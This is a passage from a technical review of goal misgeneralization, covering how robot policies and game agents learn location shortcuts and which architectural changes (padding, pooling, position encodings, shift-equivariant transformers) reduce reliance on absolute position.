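Zhang and colleagues turned the masking experiment into a correction that needs no further training. At each step of generating actions, π0.5 predicts a direction v. Their method, Pathway-Separated Guidance, computes the prediction twice more: once with the main camera's image tokens unable to read the names of objects (v_no-names), and once with the direct path blocked (v_no-direct). The differences estimate what each path contributes:

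v_g = v − v_no-names

v_d = v − v_no-direct.

The corrected direction is

v′ = v + 5v_g − v_d,

which amplifies the contribution of the path through the image and removes that of the direct path. The correction applies to the arm's motion but not to the gripper command.

In an example with movement along a single line, the object is to the right (positive) and its old place is to the left. With v = −2, the arm would move left. If the prediction is −3 without the names, v_g = 1. If it is 0.5 without the direct path, v_d = −2.5. The corrected direction is −2 + 5 + 2.5 = 5.5, so the arm moves right.

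On the Object suite with moved objects, the correction raised the share of attempts in which π0.5 reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the share in which it completed the task from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success fell slightly on standard LIBERO, from 96.7% to 95.2%, and from 85.8% to 82.5% on the LIBERO-Plus layout tests. Each query also took about 50% longer.

Zhang and colleagues chose the weights 5 and 1 using tasks that overlapped with the test. On attempts that shared no task or starting state with those used to choose the weights, the reaching rate still rose from 18.2% to 42.5% and the success rate from 13.9% to 28.2%.

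A simpler correction, which strengthens the effect of the whole instruction, did not help overall. It slightly lowered average reaching for moved objects, and cut reaches for the alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. One would expect this from the masking experiment, since strengthening the whole instruction also strengthens the pull towards the object's old location.

The gains depend on whether the model can already find the object and on how far the object has moved. The arm's reaches for the moved milk rose from 0 to 46 of 50, but it never reached the moved barbecue sauce, whose name did not draw attention to the right object. In π0, the correction raised reaching only from 0% to 1.2%. In a separate test on the Goal suite, with targets more than 30 centimetres from their usual places, reaching rose from 24% to 50%. Replacing v_g with a push towards the target's true position raised it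 to 81%, but only 18% of those attempts completed the task, so getting the hand to the object was not the only difficulty at such distances.

### Motor programs tied to coordinates

Grant and colleagues studied the same behavior by recording a policy's activations while it carried out task A in one scene. They then ran the policy on task B in a different scene and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones at every step. When they did this in two late layers of the action expert, π0.5 moved more like the recording of task A than the recording of task B in 99.6% of 1,968 attempts. It completed task B in 2.6% of them.

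Random activations of the same size did not have this effect. In 200 attempts, the resulting movements resembled task A more than task B 45.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The effect varied between models, from over 96% in OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA to 57% in GR00T N1.5 and 52% in SmolVLA. These percentages exclude steps where the two similarities were nearly equal, which made up 60% of the steps in X-VLA.

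Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies learn motor programs tied to coordinates in the workspace, and that the scene determines which one runs. They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm, after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. The arm went to the moved object without the recorded activations, but with them it went to the old coordinates in all 50 attempts and closed on the wrong block or on nothing.

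That last result limits what the transplant shows about ordinary behaviour. Even a policy that tracked objects perfectly would need late activations that specify where the hand should go. Copying those activations from an old scene would send the hand to the old place, because the copies replace what the policy has just computed from its cameras. The experiment shows that late activations in π0.5 encode a specific movement to a specific place. It does not show that the policy normally ignores where the object is.

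The claim that the scene selects the program fits some models better than others. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96% of attempts on the Object suite, which is consistent with it relying on the scene. On the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share a scene, it succeeded in only 12%. π0.5's success rate on the Object suite fell from 91.0% to 31.6% without an instruction, so the scene could only partly make up for the missing instruction. When Zhang and colleagues gave π0.5 a new instruction in a familiar scene, it usually went to the place associated with the instruction rather than the one associated with the scene.

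### A proxy goal or a replayed movement?

A robot arm that closes its gripper where the object used to be might be repeating a series of movements, or it might be trying to reach that location by whatever movements are needed. Only the second would be a location proxy like the maze mouse's. The mouse faced a new maze each time, so it had to find a new route to reach the corner. A LIBERO arm follows nearly the same path in every demonstration, so the two explanations usually predict the same behaviour.

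An arm that repeats its usual actions and an arm that heads for the object's old place behave differently when the arm starts somewhere new. Suppose the object normally stands 40 centimetres to the right of the hand, and the hand now starts 10 centimetres further left. Because the actions are displacements, an arm that repeats them moves 40 centimetres and stops 10 centimetres short of the old place. An arm heading for the old place moves 50 centimetres.

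The LIBERO-Plus tests that change the robot's starting pose record whether a policy succeeded, but not where the hand went. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6%, which would fit a replayed movement, though an unfamiliar pose might also disrupt the policy in other ways. The policy in *ΔWAM* succeeded in 96.2% of these tests, and the best competing policy in about 90%. Policies this reliable must adjust their movements to the starting pose. But the object stayed in its usual place, so the tests can't show whether these policies were following the object or heading for a remembered location.

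Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence against pure replay. They ran 381 tests of π0.5 with changed scenes or instructions and compared each attempt with the demonstrated behaviours. In 69% the arm carried out a familiar behaviour from training, in 27% it followed the changed task at least approximately, and in 4% its movements had no coherent pattern. When they moved the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it. When they swapped the target with another object, the arm often went to the target's old place and took the wrong object. They then placed the wrong object slightly away from the target's old place, and in all nine tests the arm followed the wrong object to its new position.

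An arm that repeated its movements exactly, or went to exact coordinates, would have missed that object, and one that looked for the requested object would have gone elsewhere. The behaviour fits a mixed rule, in which the arm uses memory to reach the approximate place and vision to find whatever is there. Nine tests are few, but Zhang and colleagues also found that the action tokens' attention to an object weakened as the gripper got further from it, especially through the wrist camera. That pattern could produce such a rule.

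This rule may also explain why two experiments on real arms seem to disagree. Without transplanted activations, the arm that Grant and colleagues tested followed an object moved by 10 to 15 centimetres, which may be close enough for vision to correct the movement. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on a different arm with 400 demonstrations in one layout, and it succeeded in only 3 of 40 attempts with objects in new positions, compared with 40 of 40 in the familiar layout. (More varied demonstrations largely prevented this.)

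The mixed rule resembles a location proxy more than a replayed recording, because the arm adjusts its movements and grasps the wrong object competently. The arm keeps its skills, as goal misgeneralization requires, but the evidence that it pursues a different goal is weaker, because none of these experiments forced it to reach the old place by an unfamiliar route.

Researchers could test this by moving the object far away, leaving its old place empty, and then blocking the arm's usual path or pushing it off course. An arm that still reached the old place would be behaving as though that place were its goal, whereas one that repeated its usual movements would end up somewhere else. Grant and colleagues suggest also shifting or rotating the whole simulated world to see whether the arm's destination moves with it. If it does, the policy has tied its movements to the surrounding scene rather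 than to fixed coordinates in the workspace.

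## Is leaked position information what makes location goals possible?

The maze mouse goes to a corner, the robot arm reaches for where an object used to be, and the networks that control them can compute where things are in the picture. This leaked position information makes such goals possible if an agent could not have them without it. That is true of a goal that is just a spot in the picture. But most of the known cases also fit other kinds of goal, which an agent could pursue without knowing absolute position.

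### The symmetry argument

A policy outputs actions such as "up" or "right", which mean the same thing wherever the agent stands. The relevant property is therefore invariance. If o is the picture that the agent receives and π(a | o) is the probability of action a, a shift-invariant policy satisfies

π(a | T_s o) = π(a | o),

where T_s again shifts the picture by s places. Suppose that a mouse, M, is on a blank floor and its goal is the middle square, which nothing marks. Here are two pictures it might receive:

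| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | · · · · · | · · · · · |
| Middle row | · M · · · | · · · M · |
| Bottom row | · · · · · | · · · · · |

Picture B is picture A shifted two squares to the right. The mouse should go right in A and left in B, but an invariant policy must give each move the same probability in both. If the mouse goes right with probability p, it moves correctly with probability p in A and at most 1 − p in B. Its average probability of a correct move is therefore at most one half, no better than choosing left or right by coin toss. The same problem arises for any unmarked spot that lies between the mouse's positions in two shifted copies.

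Any source of absolute position removes this restriction. After flattening, for example, the network has separate weights for each column, so it can favour "right" when the mouse is in the first two columns and "left" when it is in the last two. Padding and positional encodings also make the two pictures distinguishable. The same reasoning explains why circular padding stopped networks from classifying red and green blocks by their height.

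An agent with memory could also get around the restriction. If it always started in the same place, it could count its steps and stop after the right number. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, but its network has no memory.

### What a visible landmark changes

If both pictures also have a wall, W, in the last column, their middle rows become "· M · · W" and "· · · M W". The pictures are no longer shifted copies of each other, because the mouse is three squares from the wall in A and one square from it in B. The middle square is two squares from the wall, so a policy that goes right when the wall is farther away than that, and left when it is closer, reaches the middle square from either side. This policy is fully invariant, because shifting the mouse and the wall together doesn't change the distance between them. It only needs a receptive field wide enough to include both.

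The goal is the same square as before, but the wall has turned an absolute position into a relative one. Whether a location goal needs leaked position therefore depends on what fixes the location:

| What the agent seeks | Example | Does it need absolute position in the picture? |
|---|---|---|
| A pixel location | The middle of a blank floor | Yes |
| A place that scenery marks | The corner where two walls meet | No |
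| A direction of movement | Further to the right | No |
| A target in the robot's own coordinates | A point 40 centimetres in front of the arm's base | No |

A policy that always moves right satisfies the invariance equation trivially, because it gives the same action for every picture. A robot arm can calculate the position h of its hand from its joint angles. If it has learned a target g in the same coordinates, it can move by g − h whatever the camera shows.

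### The game agents could use absolute position

The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained used a convolutional network called Impala, which has both padding and flattening. Impala was the default network in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the Procgen games. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) describes Impala as flattening its final feature maps.

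The size of the maze network supports this. Mini and colleagues report that it has 3.5 million parameters. Its middle layers have 128 channels, four times the usual number for Impala. If the other layers are wider by the same factor, the fifteen convolutional layers have a little over 1.5 million parameters. Flattening an eight-by-eight map with 128 channels into a dense layer with 256 outputs adds 8 × 8 × 128 × 256, or about 2.1 million, which brings the total close to the reported figure. With global pooling, the dense layer would add only about 33,000.

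The sizes of the feature maps show that the convolutions use padding. The input picture is 64 by 64 pixels, and the layer with the cheese-tracking channels has maps of 16 by 16 cells. Two halvings account for the whole reduction, so the convolutions in between can't have trimmed the edges. The padding is presumably zeros, the default in PyTorch, the library Langosco and colleagues used.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the maze experiment and concluded that the agent always learns a location instead of a feature such as the cheese. They suggest that location may be simpler to learn, that the cheese may not stand out, or that the input gives clearer cues about position "in the form of coordinates". They did not test these explanations. The third is imprecise, because the agent receives a picture,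 not coordinates, and would have to work out position from the network's borders and dense layer or from the scenery. "Always" is also too strong, because they report that agents trained with the cheese spread over a larger region learned a goal that generalized.

### The end of a CoinRun level has no fixed place in the picture

A CoinRun picture shows only part of the level. The documentation of *Procgen Benchmark* lists a setting, on by default, that centres the view on the agent, and Langosco and colleagues report no change to it. *Understanding RL Vision*, which analyses an agent trained on the original version of CoinRun, calls the game a side-scrolling platformer. As the agent runs, the level moves past it, so the end wall enters the picture from the right and then moves towards the middle.

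An agent that sought a particular pixel location would therefore have no reason to run to the end of the level. The actor keeps running through a permeable wall, which is consistent with a directional goal, while the critic assigns high value to the wall, which is consistent with a goal marked by scenery. A fully translation-invariant network could have learned either goal.

In a view that keeps the agent at the centre, an object's absolute position in the picture also gives its position relative to the agent. For example, a coin ten pixels to the right of the centre is ten pixels to the right of the agent. Position information could then help the agent reach the coin, so removing it might make the intended goal harder to learn without discouraging the habit of moving right.

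### How the mouse could identify the corner

*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) describes the maze game's picture as containing the mouse, the full maze and the goal. Cobbe and colleagues restrict the view to a patch around the mouse only in a variant that tests memory. Because the whole maze is normally visible, a fixed place in the picture is a possible goal for the mouse.

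But the pixel position of the maze's top-right corner depends on the maze's size. Mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and smaller ones are centered in a 25 by 25 grid and surrounded by solid wall. In a maze k squares wide, the top-right square is in column 13 + (k − 1)/2 of the grid, which is column 14 in the smallest mazes, column 19 in a maze of width 13, and column 25 in the largest. Between the smallest and largest mazes, the corner moves 11 squares to the right, or about 28 pixels in a picture 64 pixels wide, and the same distance up.

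No single pixel location would have worked in every training maze. The mouse could still have learned to get as close as possible to the top-right corner of the picture, because the open square nearest to that point is always the corner of the maze. It could also have learned to look for the place where the surrounding walls meet. Both goals lead to the same behaviour in every training maze.

The largest mazes complicate the second possibility. The smallest maze is a U shape whose open squares run along the outside of its three-by-three block, so the block doesn't include an outer wall. A 25 by 25 maze of the same design fills the grid, leaving no room for an outer wall. Its corner is also the corner of the picture, which a network can detect from its padding. But even here the mouse doesn't strictly need coordinates, because a network can find the corner by comparing open squares and picking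 the one with none further up or further to the right.

In the first results the maze researchers published online, the cheese's distance from the top-right corner was the best predictor of whether the mouse would reach it. A reader asked why this distance should matter if convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere. One of the researchers replied that the strength of the relationship was slightly surprising, but not because of the convolutions. The researcher argued that if identical filters made this result surprising, it should be just as surprising that the mouse behaves differently in a dead end and a long corridor, or that it goes to the top right at all.

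The reply is right that identical filters don't rule out the effect, but its examples have different explanations. A dead end has a distinctive local shape, which the same filter can detect anywhere. A deep enough network can measure the distance between the cheese and the corner without absolute position, because both are visible. Going to the top right could depend on scenery, a direction or a pixel location. Identical filters would rule out only dependence on pixel location, and only if the network had no padding, flattening or other source of position.

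The researcher also plotted how often the mouse reached the cheese against its horizontal and vertical offset from the corner, using 10,000 mazes. The mouse always reached cheese within the five-by-five training region, and its success rate declined nonlinearly with distance beyond it. The researcher cautioned that this was not direct evidence of a causal effect.

### Signs of a pixel location in the maze network

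In their statistical analysis, Mini and colleagues also tried predicting the mouse's choices from the cheese's position in the picture, measured as its distance from the bottom-left corner of the 25 by 25 grid. By itself, this distance was a less accurate predictor than always guessing "cheese", which was right 71.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the cheese to the maze's own top-right square predicted the choices with 77.3% accuracy, and the number of steps between them with 73.2%.

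This suggests that the mouse's behaviour depends more on the layout of the maze than on the coordinates of the picture, but the evidence is weak because distance from the bottom left is a poor measure of closeness to the top right. For example, the bottom-right square of the largest maze is 24 squares from the grid's bottom-left square, while the top-right square of the smallest maze is about 18 squares from it.

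Other observations seem to favour a pixel location. The mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze reached closer to the corner of the whole picture, but such mazes are also usually larger, so the stronger attraction may come from their size. When Turner took a top-right vector from a small maze and added it in a larger one, the mouse sometimes went to the middle, roughly where the small maze's corner had been in the picture.

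This second result would not require leaked position. A feature map has the same layout as the picture, even in a fully equivariant network. If a network marks a corner by raising the activation at the corresponding cell, copying that activation into the network's run on another maze marks the same part of the new picture. The copied vector therefore specifies a pixel location, even if the network found the corner from its walls. Steering the mouse by changing one cell of a cheese-tracking channel would not require leaked position either, for the same reason.

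### Keys that the agent cannot collect

In another game, position information could have prevented a mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect keys and open chests in a maze, rewarding it only for opening chests. The top-right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent already holds. When they tested the agent in mazes with more keys than chests, it sometimes spent the rest of the round trying to reach the keys shown in that corner.

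An invariant policy has trouble telling a displayed key from a real one if their surroundings look alike. A policy with absolute position could learn to ignore any key in the part of the screen where keys are displayed. Langosco and colleagues used the same type of network for this agent, so it had the necessary information but did not use it reliably. Training may have done little to reinforce the distinction. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could usually use its keys and seldom had many on display.

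### Robot arms and the coordinates of the hand

In the standard LIBERO tasks, the camera, the table and the robot's base stay fixed relative to each other. An object's original position is therefore fixed in the image, relative to the scenery and in the robot's coordinates. If the arm reaches for that position after the object has moved, its goal could be defined in any of these three ways.

In the instruction shortcut, an object's name sends the arm to a remembered place. This fits especially well with a target in the robot's coordinates, because the name could call up the target without the main camera. If the shortcut works this way, removing position information from the image encoder would not remove the shortcut. The model could store the target in the part that generates movements.

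Moving only the camera would help separate these explanations. Suppose the camera turns slightly, so that everything appears further left in the picture. An arm whose target is in its own coordinates would still reach for the same place on the table, while an arm whose target is a pixel location would reach further to the right. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera, but it records only success or failure, not where the hand went.

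### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only an agent's padding, pooling or encoding and then moves the goal. The closest is by Trumpp and colleagues, who replaced flattening with global average pooling in Procgen agents. This raised scores most in games where the view doesn't follow the agent, and they suggest that lower sensitivity to shifts may explain the improvement. The scores came from ordinary new levels, so they don't show where an agent would go if the goal moved.

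The experiment would need one network that can use absolute position and another that cannot. Global pooling alone would not guarantee that a network cannot use position. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) found that a ResNet-50 with global average pooling still recognised objects at some locations but not others, in a checkerboard pattern. The Impala network halves the resolution of its feature maps three times, so even with circular padding and global pooling it would be invariant only to shifts by multiples of eight pixels.

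A further problem is that each square in the maze pictures is 64/25, or 2.56, pixels wide, so its edges line up with the pixels differently from column to column. Small differences in how the game draws the squares could reveal the column, much as colour fringes revealed the position of patches in photographs. Drawing each square exactly eight pixels wide, in a picture of 200 by 200 pixels, would solve both problems. Shifting the maze by one square would then give an exact copy, and the second network would have to respond to it in the same way.

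Researchers could train both networks on two tasks:

- **An unmarked place.** The mouse starts at a random square on a blank floor that wraps round at the edges. The cheese is always at the same square, which nothing else marks.
- **A marked corner.** The mouse is in a maze 13 squares wide in the middle of the picture, with solid wall around it. The cheese is always in the maze's top-right corner.

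They would then move the cheese and record whether each mouse went to the cheese, the old place or neither. Only the network with absolute position could consistently seek the old place on the blank floor, but both networks could go to the corner in the maze. If the invariant network went to the corner less often, that would mean leaked position makes the corner goal more likely but isn't necessary for it. To rule out a difference in skill, the researchers would also have to train both networks with the cheese in random places and check that both found it equally well.

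A final test would shift the whole maze six squares up and six to the right. The middle square of the maze would then be where the corner used to be in the picture. A mouse that stopped there would be seeking a pixel location, while one that continued to the corner would be following the scenery or a direction. Researchers could try this on the existing maze agents, but those agents have only seen mazes in the centre of the picture and might fail just because the view is unfamiliar.

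## Which architectural changes reduce reliance on location, and what do they cost?

A network gets information about absolute position from several sources, and most architectural changes remove only some of them. The table lists the main changes and the sources that remain after each.

| Change | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Full convolution | Responses lost at the border | The frame of zeros where it is visible, strides, flattening |
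| Circular padding | The border | The seam between opposite edges, strides, flattening |
| Mirror padding | The frame of zeros | Some lost responses, strides, flattening |
| Blurring before subsampling | Most differences between odd and even columns | Borders, flattening |
| Global average pooling | Separate weights for each location | Borders, strides |
| Distance penalties in a transformer | The coordinates in learned or rotary encodings | The grid that cuts the image into patches |

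Most published tests of these changes measure how much a network's output varies when the image shifts. Few use training data in which location is misleading, so there is more evidence that the changes make networks less sensitive to location than that they prevent location shortcuts.

### Padding

Full convolution pads the image widely enough for the filter to use every pixel equally. It stopped networks from classifying red and green blocks by their height in the image, provided that the padded zeros matched the background. Kayhan and van Gemert also tested it on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. They trained four residual networks on central crops, then shifted each test image diagonally, one pixel at a time, for 64 steps. The table gives the average accuracy over these steps. BlurPool blurs feature maps before shrinking them.

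| Network | Ordinary zero padding | Full convolution | Ordinary padding and BlurPool | Full convolution and BlurPool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.43 | 82.74 | 81.96 | 83.95 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.06 | 85.66 | 83.73 | 86.91 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.36 | 87.92 | 87.50 | 88.93 |
| ResNet-101 | 86.95 | 87.78 | 88.22 | 88.73 |

Full convolution helped every network, but ResNet-101, the deepest, gained least. Kayhan and van Gemert suggest that it has enough filters to learn many variants of an object's location. ResNet-34 gave the same label to two randomly chosen shifts of an image 87.6% of the time with ordinary padding and 90.1% with full convolution. Even a network without any position information would probably not reach 100%, because shifting a photograph changes what is visible at its edges.

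The benefit was greatest when training data was scarce. With 50 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, full convolution raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%, but with all the images it made little difference. On UCF101, a set of 13,000 video clips of 101 kinds of action, it raised the accuracy of a video version of ResNet-34 from 37.0% to 46.9%. This fits the view that networks pick up accidental links between location and class when they have few examples. But full convolution also gives pixels near the edge more influence, which might help for other reasons.

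Full padding requires more computation because it enlarges the feature maps. With filters three cells wide, a map of 7 by 7 cells grows to 13 by 13 after three layers, which more than triples the number of cells. Alsallakh and colleagues call full padding impractical for this reason, but Kayhan and van Gemert found that it made ResNet-50 take 15% longer to train, which many developers could accept. Networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also need extra padding on the skipped values so that the sizes match.

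Circular padding keeps feature maps the same size but puts content from opposite edges side by side. This is harmless for panoramic images, whose edges meet, but in other images it treats distant regions as adjacent.

Mirror padding fills the border with nearby content. Alsallakh and colleagues used a version that repeats the outermost pixel, so the row 3, 7, 4 becomes 3, 3, 7, 4, 4. In their traffic-light detector, it helped most when predicted boxes had to be accurate. Average precision rose from 80.2% to 83.2% when the required overlap with the true box was a fifth, and from 3.7% to 8.4% when it was three-quarters.

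A network can still detect a mirrored border. The filter y[t] = x[t] − x[t−1] gives exactly 0 in the first cell of every image, because the padded neighbour is a copy of that cell, and exact zeros are rare inside a textured picture. Alsallakh and colleagues also note that with mirror padding the filter uses each pixel equally often, but not with the same weights. A three-cell filter applies its left-hand weight to the first pixel twice and never applies its right-hand weight to it. The copying filter y[t] = x[t+1] therefore loses a bright pixel in the first cell, as it does with zero padding.

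Kayhan and van Gemert say that circular padding adds no overhead, but Alsallakh and colleagues report that zero padding can make training and inference up to 50% faster than other padding methods. The convolutions need the same number of multiplications either way, so the difference in speed probably depends on the software, which may handle zeros within the convolution but have to copy other border values first.

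*Random Padding Data Augmentation* (2023) keeps the padding but randomly varies its thickness on each side of the feature map, which makes the border a less reliable guide to position. It uses the read-out developed by Islam and colleagues to compare the position information in networks with random and ordinary padding, and argues that random padding reduces it. The method can make position information less precise more easily than it can remove it. For example, if the border of a map 56 cells wide moves by one cell, a network can still distinguish the left half from the right.

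### Blurring before subsampling

A stride of two can make a network's response depend on whether an object is in an odd or an even column. In a row of eight cells, a stride of two might keep only cells 1, 3, 5 and 7. If the row is all 0 except for a 4 in the fourth cell, the result is 0, 0, 0, 0, and the 4 is lost. If the 4 is in the fifth cell instead, the result is 0, 0, 4, 0.

Blurring spreads the value before the network discards any cells. It replaces each cell with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The kept cells are then 0, 1, 1, 0 for the original position and 0, 0, 2, 0 after the shift. Their average is now the same, although their maximum still differs. Blurring also removes fine detail. For example, a row that alternates between 0 and 4 becomes 2 everywhere away from its ends.

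In the diagonal-shift test, BlurPool alone raised ResNet-34's accuracy by 1.7 points, full convolution alone by 3.6, and both together by 4.9. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, as expected if the methods address different sources of sensitivity. Blurring is unlikely to do much to stop a network from learning goals such as "go to the top right", because the network can't use strides to tell one side of the image from the other without a border.

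### Pooling instead of flattening

Global average pooling removes the most direct source of position information, a dense layer's separate weights for each location. Trumpp and colleagues discovered pooling's value for game agents partly by accident, when a programming mistake deleted nearly all the weights in the dense layer that follows flattening and the agent still played well. They then added global average pooling to Impala, the standard network for the Procgen games, and called the result Impoola.

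The agents trained on a fixed set of 200 levels for each game and were tested on new ones. Scores were scaled so that random play gets 0 and perfect play gets 1, then averaged over the middle half of the results from all games and runs. The largest Impoola network scored 17% higher than the largest Impala network, with 35% fewer parameters.

Trumpp and colleagues measured sensitivity to location in Bigfish, a game in which the agent's fish eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. They shifted all the fish together against a still background and added up the absolute changes in the action probabilities. The fish kept their relative positions, so the best move should usually have stayed the same. Impala's probabilities changed considerably, while Impoola's were much more stable. Global max pooling reduced the sensitivity less than Impoola's average pooling did.

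The higher scores may not come from this stability, because pooling also shrinks the network. At twice the standard width, Impala has 1,441,680 parameters and Impoola has 409,488. The dense layer accounts for the whole difference, with 1,048,832 parameters after flattening and 16,640 after pooling.

Impoola may outperform Impala because its smaller dense layer is easier to train or less able to memorise the training levels. Trumpp and colleagues think lower sensitivity to location is the better explanation, because the gains were largest in games where the view isn't centred on the agent. In CoinRun and Ninja, where it is centred, Impala did better on the easy setting, especially early in training. But on the hard setting, Impoola eventually did better in the games with a centred view too. They suggest that position information helps at first in such games but later encourages overfitting.

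A version that averages each feature map down to two by two cells did better than Impala in games without a centred view, though not as well as Impoola, and matched Impala in games with one. It might suit an agent that needs a rough sense of position, but it would do little against a corner goal, because four cells give the dense layer enough information to identify which quarter of the picture an object is in.

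These scores don't show whether pooling prevents goal misgeneralization, because the coin in CoinRun is still at the right end of the new levels. An agent that has learned only to run right could improve its score by getting better at jumping over obstacles. Impoola also keeps its padding, from which a network can recover location even after global pooling.

### Replacing a transformer's position encoding

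Pawlowsky and colleagues removed coordinates from two trained vision transformers, DINOv2 and DINOv3, by replacing their positional encodings with ALiBi, which lowers the attention between two patches as the distance between them grows. They then trained each altered model to reproduce the original model's features on ordinary photographs, which avoided retraining from scratch. To avoid passing on the original's positional bias, they set the four channels that most strongly encoded position in those target features to zero.

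They measured distances as if opposite edges of the image met, which prevents the edges from serving as landmarks. Suppose that four patches stand in a row, their contents produce equal scores, and attention halves with each step. Without wrapping, an end patch's weight on itself is

1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.533,

while its neighbour's weight on itself is

1 / (1/2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 0.444.

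With wrapped distances, every patch is at distance 0 from itself, distance 1 from two other patches and distance 2 from the fourth. Each patch's weight on itself is therefore 0.444.

On microscope images, the probe's R² for patch coordinates fell from 0.86 to −0.06 in DINOv2 and from 0.97 to −0.31 in DINOv3. Some positional information remained on photographs of textures, with scores of 0.26 and 0.17. Simpler remedies removed much less of it. Setting DINOv2's four most positional channels to zero lowered its score on microscope images only to 0.84, and a separate network trained to clean up its features lowered it to 0.80. When Pawlowsky and colleagues repeated the retraining with a sinusoidal encoding, the bias returned, so the improvement depended on the kind of encoding, not just the retraining.

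The change also affected a common task in materials science, in which researchers label a few pixels of a microscope image by hand and train a small classifier to label the rest. With DINOv2's original features, the classifier missed some materials in parts of the image, but its results were much more even with the ALiBi versions. The labels in these examples were very sparse, which makes location shortcuts more likely. Pawlowsky and colleagues note that more labels, placed closer together, can also improve the other models' results.

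The altered DINOv2 kept most of its ability to separate objects in ordinary photographs. On ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with a label for every pixel, the original, the ALiBi version and a version with no encoding all scored between 0.235 and 0.240 for overlap with the true regions. But the ALiBi version needed 765 megabytes of memory instead of 240 for an image 1,500 pixels wide and high. It also handled large objects less well. In an enlarged picture of a dog, patches on the dog's head no longer had similar features, because the model responded more to local colour and texture. Leaving the distances unnormalised reduced this problem but brought back some positional bias.

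A more drastic change is to remove all position encodings. In a picture of a star on a plain background, moving the star by a whole number of patches then only reorders the tokens, so the predicted class can't change. The model therefore can't learn a location shortcut in this setting, but it also loses the relative positions of an object's parts.

Liu and colleagues measured this loss by training the same transformer on 100 ImageNet classes with different encodings:

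| Encoding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.64% |
| ALiBi | 65.94% |
| Learned | 66.01% |
| RoPE | 68.09% |
| None, but trained to predict coordinates | 72.26% |

For the last row, they added a second error to the training objective:

total error = classification error + 300 × coordinate error.

A small extra network makes the predictions. It lengthened training by 0.6%, and the researchers remove it afterwards, so it doesn't slow the trained model. RoPE lengthened training by 9.6% and evaluation by 14.4%. But the new objective made the model more sensitive to image size. When Liu and colleagues reduced the test images from 224 to 160 pixels, accuracy fell by 12 points, compared with 8 for RoPE. Training on several image sizes prevented most of this drop.

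Because such a model can infer coordinates only from content, a different problem could arise if an object is always in the same place in training. If cheese was always in the top right, its features might come to indicate "top right" even when the cheese is somewhere else. This might not affect a classifier, but it could mislead an agent that used those features to navigate. Liu and colleagues tested only classification, segmentation and depth estimation, so this risk is untested.

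### Vision transformers that tolerate shifts

Relative encodings don't make a vision transformer equivariant to every shift, because the model cuts the image into patches along a fixed grid. If an object moves by half a patch, the contents of its patches change. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim et al., 2023) solved this by making the grid depend on the image.

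Suppose a row of pixels is 1, 5, 2, 0, the row wraps round, and each patch is two pixels wide. There are two possible grids. The first has patches (1, 5) and (2, 0), and the second has (5, 2) and (0, 1). One rule is to add up the pixels in each patch, square these totals, and use the grid with the larger sum of squares. The first grid has totals of 6 and 2, which give 40, and the second has totals of 7 and 1, which give 50, so the rule selects the second. If the row shifts to 0, 1, 5, 2, the rule still gives the same two patches, but in a different order.

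Rojas-Gomez and colleagues applied similar rules to every step that depends on a grid and wrapped the relative position encodings. They tested four transformers on ImageNet by comparing the predicted labels for two random shifts of each image. The table gives the percentage of pairs with the same label, before and after the change, and the reduction in images processed per second.

| Model | Wrapped shifts | Ordinary shifts | Loss of speed |
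|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 86.7 → 99.98 | 92.4 → 93.2 | 10% |
| SwinV2 | 87.7 → 99.98 | 93.2 → 94.0 | 14% |
| CvT | 86.9 → 100 | 92.8 → 93.4 | 11% |
| MViTv2 | 90.0 → 100 | 93.9 → 94.1 | 20% |

The near-perfect results apply only to wrapped shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image return on the other. In ordinary shifts, such as when a camera moves, new content enters the image instead, and consistency improved by less than one percentage point. The improvement was larger for the small images in CIFAR-10, where Swin's consistency rose from 86.4% to 96.0%. Accuracy on unshifted images stayed about the same or improved in nearly every case.

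*Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) uses a related method and tests each image with 30 shifts, counting the image as correct only if the model is right every time. The method raised a small vision transformer's score on this test by 22.4 percentage points (a relative increase of 41.6%), which implies a rise from about 54% to 76%.

Choosing a grid handles shifts by whole pixels but not by fractions of a pixel, which are common when a camera moves. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, combined blurring, circular padding and a different form of attention. They used no position encoding. Ordinary attention compares every patch with every other patch, but theirs compares channels. If K and Q hold the keys and queries, with one row per patch and each column scaled to length 1, the layer computes

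(KᵀQ)_ab = Σ_i K_ia Q_ib.

The sum runs over all patches i, so a wrapped shift reorders its terms without changing the result. The layer turns these sums into weights that mix the channels of each patch's value vector, so its outputs move with the image. With suitable blurring, the same property holds for shifts by fractions of a pixel.

The small version of Michaeli and Soudry's model classified 81.8% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 82.0% for the original model it was based on. After a wrapped shift of half a pixel or a similar fraction, 99.4% of its predicted labels stayed the same, compared with 89.8% for the original. When an adversary chose the worst whole-pixel shift on a set grid, its accuracy was 81.3%, compared with 70.9% for the original. The blurring steps require extra computation. Michaeli and Soudry also tried activation functions that would have made the model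 perfectly invariant, but these reduced its accuracy significantly.

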